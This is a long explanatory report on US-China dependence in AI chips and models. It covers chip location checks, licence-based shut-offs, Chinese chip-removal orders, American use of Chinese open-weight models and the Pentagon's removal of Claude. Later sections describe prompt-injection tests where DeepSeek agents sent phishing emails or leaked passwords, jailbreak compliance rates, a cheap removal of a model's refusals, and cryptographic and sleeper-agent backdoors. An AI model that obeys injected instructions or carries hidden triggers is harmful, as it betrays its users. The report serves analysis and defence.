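The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since 2022, and smugglers have helped Chinese buyers evade the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has too few resources to follow chips through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2025 Bill Foster, a US congressman who had designed chips as a physicist, proposed building some of the enforcement into the chips. He told Reuters he wanted rules for tracking accelerators after their sale and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up.

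Foster and other members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that it would have required companies such as Nvidia to add location verification to chips before exporting them. The bill was milder than Foster's first idea. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left slowing chips down, as a possible penalty, to a later study.

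Chinese officials took the proposals as a warning. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. Washington had only just agreed to let H20 sales resume. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the same two reasons.

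Neither is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. The regulator did not describe a hidden function or any test that had found one. Its worry about tracking had some basis, since Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology needed for it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts had agreed with him. But a chip with the parts for a location check does not necessarily perform one, and the bill was not law.

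Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published a longer denial the following week, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. Nvidia was telling Beijing that no such controls existed while urging Washington not to require them.

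The summons carried little legal force. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron, an American maker of memory chips, underwent in 2023. The regulator opened that review on 31 March and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed, without describing the flaws. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, could no longer buy Micron's products. Some also had to remove Micron chips from their supply chains, and private companies became wary of Micron.

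Micron's customers could replace its chips fairly easily, since memory makers build to common standards and several competitors sold similar products. Nvidia's customers had no such easy replacement, and Chinese officials began by discouraging purchases of its chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

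Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it wanted Chinese chipmakers to win those sales. American officials had added to the resentment by saying publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. As with the American companies that lobbied against Huawei, a commercial motive doesn't make the security worry false, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than the regulator gave.

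### How a location check becomes a shut-off

A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its response to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves that this particular chip responded. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore rule out Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a response from there would take at least 45 milliseconds.

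A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not Singapore from a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

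The check also fails if the chip does not answer. A smuggler can disconnect a server from the internet, and the authorities then know only that some chips have gone missing. To deal with that, a maker could design accelerators that need a licence to run:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence file signed by the maker.
2. It checks the signature, its own serial number and the expiry date.
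3. If the licence is valid, the chip runs until the expiry date.
4. If not, it refuses to start or runs slowly.

Whoever holds the signing key can disable such a chip without a secret command from abroad, by not issuing the next licence. Cutting the chip's connection to its maker stops new licences from arriving, so it doesn't reduce the maker's control the way removing a SIM card did with the Oslo buses.

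An American official could regard a mechanism that stops AI chips as ordinary law enforcement, since Congress would have debated it in public and it would stop a chip only if somebody had broken the rules. For a Chinese data centre, the same mechanism gives a foreign government a switch that the owner cannot remove, and that government can change the rules. Publishing the design would make it less of a backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody would be hiding it, but would not reduce that government's power over the data centre.

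Nvidia argues against such controls on the grounds that criminals and hostile states could use them too. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping access for itself. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Both points are sound, but Nvidia would lose sales if customers believed its chips had a kill switch, so it would have reason to oppose one even if engineers could make it secure.

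### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, four months after its denial, Nvidia announced software for monitoring accelerators across a customer's data centres. The company described it as "opt-in", promised to publish the code for the part that customers install, and wrote that the software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia later named the service Fleet Intelligence.

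On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia also inspects customers' sites in person. The software estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

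The requirement does not contradict Nvidia's denial. Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and Nvidia describes no way for the software to shut down a chip. But in August 2025 Nvidia defended tools like "find my phone" by saying they were optional and under the user's control. A neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's chips must now install the software. A Chinese official who doubted Nvidia's assurances in 2025 could fairly say that American pressure had changed the company's policy within sixteen months.

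In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the engineering with him privately. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which he said this. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

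Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced accelerators shipped abroad. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced accelerator to have a licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to the shut-off the Chinese regulator described in 2025.

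### The order to remove foreign chips

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had gone beyond discouraging purchases and were requiring new data centres with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025, carried by Free Malaysia Today). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

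The order could have affected many sites, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in such funding since 2021. But the sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country or only some provinces. In the one example they gave of its effect, the developer of a planned data centre in the north-west suspended the project before breaking ground.

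Reuters gave no reason for the 30 per cent line, but cost may explain it. Builders usually install the power supply and cooling before most of the chips, so a site that is 20 per cent complete may have only a few accelerators in place and the rest on order. Removal there mostly means cancelling orders and changing plans. A finished data centre has customers, working software, and racks and cables arranged around one maker's servers. Exempting finished sites would avoid most of the cost of removal while still stopping the installed base from growing. Australia avoided removal costs in the same way by deciding early on 5G.

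How close a data centre is to completion is a poor measure of risk, though. A foreign government that could switch off accelerators would do more damage at a working data centre than at one still under construction, so the order applied first to the least dangerous chips. Officials seem to have given more weight to the low cost of removal than to the size of the possible loss.

The removed chips also keep their value, unlike the Huawei equipment that American carriers must destroy. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that by late October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $890,000, for a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, about three times the price a year earlier. A state-funded project that has to give up Nvidia chips can probably sell them to a private company,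 so the order may move some distrusted chips to less sensitive owners without taking them out of use.

### Why accelerators are hard to replace

Developers write software for Nvidia's accelerators with CUDA, a set of tools Nvidia has built up since 2007. It includes ready-made routines, tuned to Nvidia's hardware, for the calculations that AI models need. To move to a Huawei chip, a company has to replace the routines it uses, rewrite any it made itself, and then find out why the new version is slower or gives slightly different results. Reuters reported in 2025 that some Chinese chips already rivalled Nvidia products, but that developers used to Nvidia's software were reluctant to adopt them.

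Training a large model also depends on the connections between chips. Thousands of accelerators each do part of a calculation, exchange results, and wait for the slowest before starting the next step. A fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting, and one faulty chip can stop the whole group.

Suppose an accelerator runs for five years on average before it fails. A group of 10,000 will then have a failure about every 4.4 hours. If each failure stops the whole group for half an hour, the group loses about a tenth of its time. If the chips fail three times as often, it loses about a quarter, even though someone who owned only one would still find it fairly reliable.

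In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to use Huawei's Ascend accelerators for its next model. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site, and the model was delayed. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to make Huawei's work for inference, which means running a finished model. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slower connections between chips and weaker software. This is a single account of one company's work, but inference is easier than training to move to different chips, because one server or a small group can often answer a user without waiting for thousands of other chips.

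Chinese companies that accept these costs may still be unable to buy enough substitutes. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). American sanctions on chipmaking equipment have held back Chinese production, making it harder for the Chinese government to remove American chips.

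In May 2025 BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators "anywhere in the world" would violate American export law, then softened this to a warning that it might. BIS did not allege a backdoor; its reason was that Huawei had probably used American technology to produce the chips without the necessary licence. China's commerce ministry answered that anyone who helped to enforce the American measure might break Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore face penalties for using Huawei's chips or for refusing to use them.

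### Chinese policy in late 2026

China's restrictions in 2026 mostly covered imports and had many exceptions. The US government had agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials might let companies buy a total of fewer than 200,000 H200s for training. The officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

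That division fits the switching costs, since Chinese chips perform worst at training. It also makes some sense for security. If a foreign government disabled the accelerators a company used for training, the company's next model would be late, but disabling those used for inference would stop services that people relied on.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments, though small quantities still got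 in through intermediaries.

Chinese officials have been more relaxed about weaker products. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government signalled it might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for high-end professional computers. According to Reuters, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Officials would probably not consider this if they believed every Nvidia chip contained a kill switch. They seem to worry more about depending on an American supplier for the most important work.

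Washington then cut the supply further with rules that, from 19 November, barred data centres outside the United States from providing Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence. Chinese companies had been getting about 30 per cent of their AI computing power that way. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives, according to Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

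Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad faced losing it through a change in American law, which required no hidden function in the chips. Those that owned Nvidia chips at home could go on using them. This is good evidence for Beijing's fear of dependence, but it doesn't support the claim that the chips contain a backdoor. The American rules may also push Chinese companies away from Nvidia more than their own government's warnings did.

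Many Nvidia accelerators are still installed in China. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its share of the Chinese market was zero, but Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates it at 55 per cent for 2025. Both figures could be right if Nvidia meant its sales at the time and Wang included H20s sold earlier in the year.

### Whether one design could satisfy both governments

Washington would want a shut-off that works against the owner's wishes, because a smuggler will not switch off his own chips. Beijing objects to such a shut-off. Requiring both governments' keys would remove the objection, but Washington could not then use the switch against smugglers whom Beijing did not want to stop.

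The conflict over location checks is narrower. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would let companies comply through site inspections, written declarations or signals from the chip. Only the signals require a reporting function on the chip.

| Arrangement | Use to Washington | Difficulty for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip reports its location | Finds chips that leave approved countries, if they answer | A foreign party learns where Chinese computing power is |
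| Inspectors count chips on site | Confirms that approved buyers still have them | Foreign inspectors enter data centres |
| Chip needs a renewable licence | Disables smuggled chips | A foreign party can stop the data centre |
| Chip for China has no tracking or shut-off | Depends on other controls | Needs proof that the functions are absent |

The last arrangement has the best chance. Washington wants location checks mainly to catch chips that reach China illegally, so the checks are of little use on chips it has licensed for sale there. Nvidia could sell China a version without them. American officials would still want to know whether the Chinese military was using such chips, and they may prefer to allow no sales. One of the bills attached to the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators to China for at least 18 months.

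Beijing would then have to verify that something was missing from the chip. Nvidia's blog post calls for "independent validation", but the company's current tools do not provide it. Nvidia says the integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence run through its own Remote Attestation Service, so the customer relies on Nvidia to confirm that a chip and its software are genuine.

An independent laboratory inspecting Nvidia's chips would need the firmware's source code, as Huawei's inspectors in Banbury did. It would also need Nvidia's circuit plans, to compare them with microscope images of sample chips. Nvidia would have to reveal some of the industry's most valuable designs to people Beijing trusted, and American export controls would probably forbid this because they cover designs as well as chips.

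A Chinese buyer could still test some things alone by running a sample of accelerators for a year or more in a sealed building with no outside connection. That should expose any licence that expired during the test, and it would let the buyer record everything the chips tried to send out. It would not expose a function set to activate on a later date or on command, and Nvidia would still control the updates.

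## AI models of disputed origin that companies have downloaded

American companies have adopted Chinese AI models because they are cheap and they work, much the same reasons that rural carriers bought from Huawei. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published a report on the trend. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes their warning that delay could lead to "another costly rip and replace effort".

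The chairmen studied three users of Chinese open-weight models: the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They had taken a position before they saw the companies' documents. When the inquiry opened in April, Moolenaar said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). But much of their evidence comes from the companies, and some of it weakens the comparison with Huawei.

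### What the three companies run

| Company | Chinese model | Use | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Assistant for guests and hosts; summaries of support cases and calls | About 80,000 exchanges and 250,000 summaries a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various tasks | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family |
| Anysphere | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Base for Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model | No figure published |

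Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. DoorDash's leaders planned to keep the company's most sensitive work with an American provider, according to Fortune (2026).

The companies have said little in public. Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and DoorDash, Cursor and Cursor's owner SpaceX did not reply (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", but gave no timetable. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

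The chairmen largely accept that explanation. In a July letter to DoorDash, reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese models could offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few American providers. In the ranking they consulted for the report, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

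Nobody knows how widely American companies use these models. The chairmen found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Uren's *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

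Both figures are poor measures of use. An engineer may download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single download. OpenRouter's users want to switch between models, so they are probably more interested in cheap models than most companies are. OpenRouter's records also exclude any use of models on companies' own servers.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

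Much depends on whether a company runs a copy of the model itself or uses the developer's app or online service.

| | Huawei base station | Chinese model on the user's servers | Chinese developer's app or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker can change it later | Yes, through updates | No | Yes, at any time |
| Maker can cut off the user | Can withhold parts and updates | Can withhold new versions only | Yes |
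| Maker receives data | Possibly, through remote maintenance | Not unless the user's system sends it | Yes |
| Removal requires | A crew at every site | New software, and sometimes retraining | Deleting the app and blocking the service |
| Finding every copy | Fairly easy, since masts are visible | Hard, especially after renaming | Fairly easy on managed devices |

Simeon Gilding argued for excluding Huawei because a supplier keeps access to its equipment after the sale. The developer of a downloaded model keeps no access, so the risk to Airbnb depends on what Alibaba had trained into Qwen by the time Airbnb downloaded it, and much less on how Beijing's intentions may change.

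Each new version brings the risk back, though, and AI companies release new versions far more often than carriers replace base stations. A careful user can test each version before installing it and keep the old one running until then. The user also has to limit what the model can access, because a model with access to email and the web can send data out even though its developer has no connection to it.

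The chairmen also fear commercial dependence. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the Chinese government has not settled its policy. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as "security and controllability".

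If Beijing stopped the releases, Airbnb's assistant would keep answering guests but gradually fall behind newer models. That is much less serious than a phone network having no spare parts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating Huawei's strategy in a different form, by giving away the weights and selling the products around them. A company that also bought Chinese cloud services or chips to run its models would find it harder to switch away.

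These models most resemble Huawei equipment in how fast their use can spread before anyone counts it. In their April letters the chairmen cited estimates that the Chinese share of the world's AI work rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. An engineer can also copy a model, alter it and rename it. Cursor's customers were using Composer 2, a model built on Kimi, but its origin became public only after an independent developer identified it. Relabelled Hikvision cameras also hid their origin from buyers, though buyers could at least open the cameras to examine them.

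Some dangers in the chairmen's report do not depend on whether American companies use these models. Hackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and testers cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. Network defenders should worry about both cases, but hackers would still have these tools if Airbnb deleted its copies of Qwen.

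### The DeepSeek bans

Governments moved quickly in early 2025 to restrict the app and website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose privacy policy said it stored users' data in China. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and on 4 February Australia ordered federal bodies to remove the company's products from their systems and devices. Texas and New York banned the app from state devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in February but let existing users continue, and the app returned to the country's app stores in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

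These removals were among the fastest of any untrusted product, probably because an official could delete the app in a minute and switch to a free competitor. Ministers could also point to data that users were already sending to China instead of relying on a forecast.

In April 2025 the House select committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. That argument does not apply to downloaded weights, and the Czech cyber security agency made this distinction in July 2025, when it warned against DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that users ran locally without connecting to the company's servers.

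The American chairmen were slower to draw this distinction. In April 2026, Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies could hand the Chinese government data they collected from Airbnb. By November, according to IANS, the two committees accepted that a company hosting the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China.

### What testers have found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents doing tasks such as handling email, and the testers hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents using the leading American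 models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

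The hijacking result matters most to a company like Airbnb, because its customers' messages could contain hidden instructions. The weakness resembles the poor engineering that inspectors found at Huawei, since any outsider could exploit it and nothing suggests that DeepSeek planted it. The tests covered particular DeepSeek models from 2025, so the result is little evidence about Alibaba's Qwen or Chinese models released since. CAISI's tests could be biased because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but the gaps it measured are too large for a small bias to explain.

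CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Companies that chose Chinese models to save money may still be saving it, because CAISI compared general models across many benchmarks, while a company can customise a small open model for one narrow task and run it cheaply.

In a study published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt, such as who the customer was, affected the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. It used the downloadable version so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results, and it gave each model in the study 30,250 prompts. Without political details, 19 per cent of R1's code had severe security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent.

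In 1,000 programs, that would mean 272 with severe flaws instead of 190. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, though it often planned the answer first. CrowdStrike thought the extra flaws were probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. A saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that researchers were bound to try, or an effect this weak. The result is still worrying, because a company that tested R1 only on ordinary prompts would have missed the extra flaws.

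The chairmen also rely on a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The practice can be legitimate, but the chairmen say the developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers.

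This finding adds a second dispute about the models' origin, because a Chinese model inside an American product may owe some of its ability to an American model. The finding may justify penalties against the developers, but it is weak evidence that a downloaded copy is dangerous to the company running it. The one risk it does suggest is that the Chinese model may have acquired the American model's abilities without its safeguards.

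### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. Their basic method uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model and keeps a secret key.
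2. It adds a hidden check for a valid signature within the input, such as a particular pattern of tiny changes to an image.
3. If the signature is absent, the model answers normally.
4. If it is present, the model gives the answer the developer wants.

A tester without the key would have to forge a valid signature, which cryptographers believe no computer can do in a reasonable time. If the trigger depends on a secret 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10,000 billion billion years to try them all. The altered model and an unaltered one would therefore behave identically on every input the tester could realistically find.

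This proof assumes that the tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers. A company that downloads a model also has its parameters and might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and her colleagues gave a second proof for that situation, but it covers simpler learning methods, which draw some of the parameters at random and never change them. The dishonest developer draws those parameters from a slightly skewed distribution, and detecting the skew would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers also think is infeasible.

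Nobody has proved the same for large language models in general. But in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built language models with cryptographic triggers that a tester could not set off, even with full access to the parameters. The tester might still notice the unusual structure that contained the trigger.

Customising a model may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such backdoors are.

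These results weaken the case for relying on tests alone. They do not raise the probability that Alibaba or Moonshot has planted a backdoor, and they apply equally to a model from an American company or a university. An attacker who triggers a backdoor gets only a false summary from a model that summarises support calls, but gets money from one that can issue refunds. A company can limit that loss without finding the backdoor by requiring a person or a separate program to approve refunds.

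### What it takes to replace a customised model

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Customisation explains much of the difference. When a company trains a model further on its own records, it changes the model's parameters, and those changes are useless in a model with a different structure. The company can repeat the training on a new model because it still has the records.

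Engineers also have to rewrite the prompts, the model's standing instructions, because two models often respond differently to the same wording. Then they have to check that the replacement handles refunds, complaints and emergencies at least as well as the old model did.

Suppose a company's assistant handles 80,000 conversations a day, each using 3,000 tokens. The customised Chinese model it runs on costs $0.30 per million tokens, and an American replacement would cost $3. An engineer costs $5,000 a week. All these prices are invented.

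| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on company records | 8 engineer-weeks, plus $20,000 of computing | $60,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and connections to other software | 12 engineer-weeks | $60,000 |
| Re-testing | 6 engineer-weeks, plus people scoring 5,000 conversations at $4 each | $50,000 |
| Running both models for 30 days | 240 million tokens a day at $3 per million | $22,000 |
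| **Total to switch** | | **$192,000** |
| **Higher running price, per year** | 240 million tokens a day at an extra $2.70 per million | **$237,000** |

The work would take two engineers about three months, followed by the month with both models running, so DoorDash's estimate for a more complicated system is believable. The company would pay about $900,000 extra over three years, only a fifth of it for the switch itself. If misuse of the Chinese model would cost the company $50 million, replacing the model would have to lower the chance of misuse over those three years by more than about 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

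A carrier replacing Huawei equipment pays most of the cost upfront, while this company pays most of it as an increase of less than a cent per conversation. A removal fund like the one for rural carriers would therefore leave most of this company's cost uncovered. An American open-weight model that was as good and as cheap to run would eliminate the extra $237,000 a year, leaving only the cost of switching.

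Anysphere would find replacement harder, because its product Composer 2 is a version of Kimi that the company trained extensively to write code. It would have to repeat that training on another base model and persuade programmers that the result was no worse.

### Bans, inventories and American alternatives

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. The main ones include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. As described, the ban would be milder than the Section 889 rule on cameras, which also covers a contractor's unrelated work. DoorDash, for example, could presumably keep using Qwen for food deliveries.

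A general ban would be hard to enforce because the models are files already on thousands of computers, and customs officers can't stop them at a port as they can a base station. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that banning the models was "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, and that trying could raise free-speech problems, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. He thought restrictions on government agencies and their suppliers were more realistic.

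Even a narrow ban requires contractors to know which models they use. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. To be useful, the list would have to give each product's original model and version, as well as the brand and any later training. It would also have to cover models inside software and services that the contractor buys.

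A company can identify an exact copy of a model by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Comparing the parameters of two models can often show that one descends from the other. A customer who reaches a model only over the internet cannot make that comparison and has to trust the seller's declaration of its origin. Distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs, is even harder to trace because the new model need not contain any of the old one's parameters.

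Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model made by training Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on answers from DeepSeek's own R1. The next month the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A rule based on who first trained a model would exclude Perplexity's and might allow DeepSeek's, while a rule based on who last trained it would do the reverse.

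Defenders of open models mostly want American ones that can compete with Chinese ones. Uren thinks the government should start an American open-weight industry "instead of just throwing sand in the gears" of China's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes legal protection for developers who release open models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairmen also want an American alternative, so they disagree with the defenders mainly about how much to restrict Chinese models before one exists.

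The Chinese objection is broader. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, at least until American open models catch up.

A company that switches to a closed American model becomes dependent on the provider in a way that a downloaded model avoids. The provider sees the company's data and can change or withdraw the model. Fortune reported Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's warning that foreign customers will adopt Chinese models as a precaution if Washington can restrict leading American ones with little notice. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's Claude showed that American users face a similar risk.

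## A removal order for an AI model: the Pentagon and Claude

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that Claude, a family of AI models from the San Francisco company Anthropic, be removed within 180 days. Officials objected to the limits Anthropic set on military use and to the control it might keep over its models, whereas the worry about Huawei was a foreign state's hold over the company. Removing Claude took about seven months, even though it required no cranes or climbing crews.

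### How Claude became hard to remove

The military began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic, the supplier, obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of Pentagon vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

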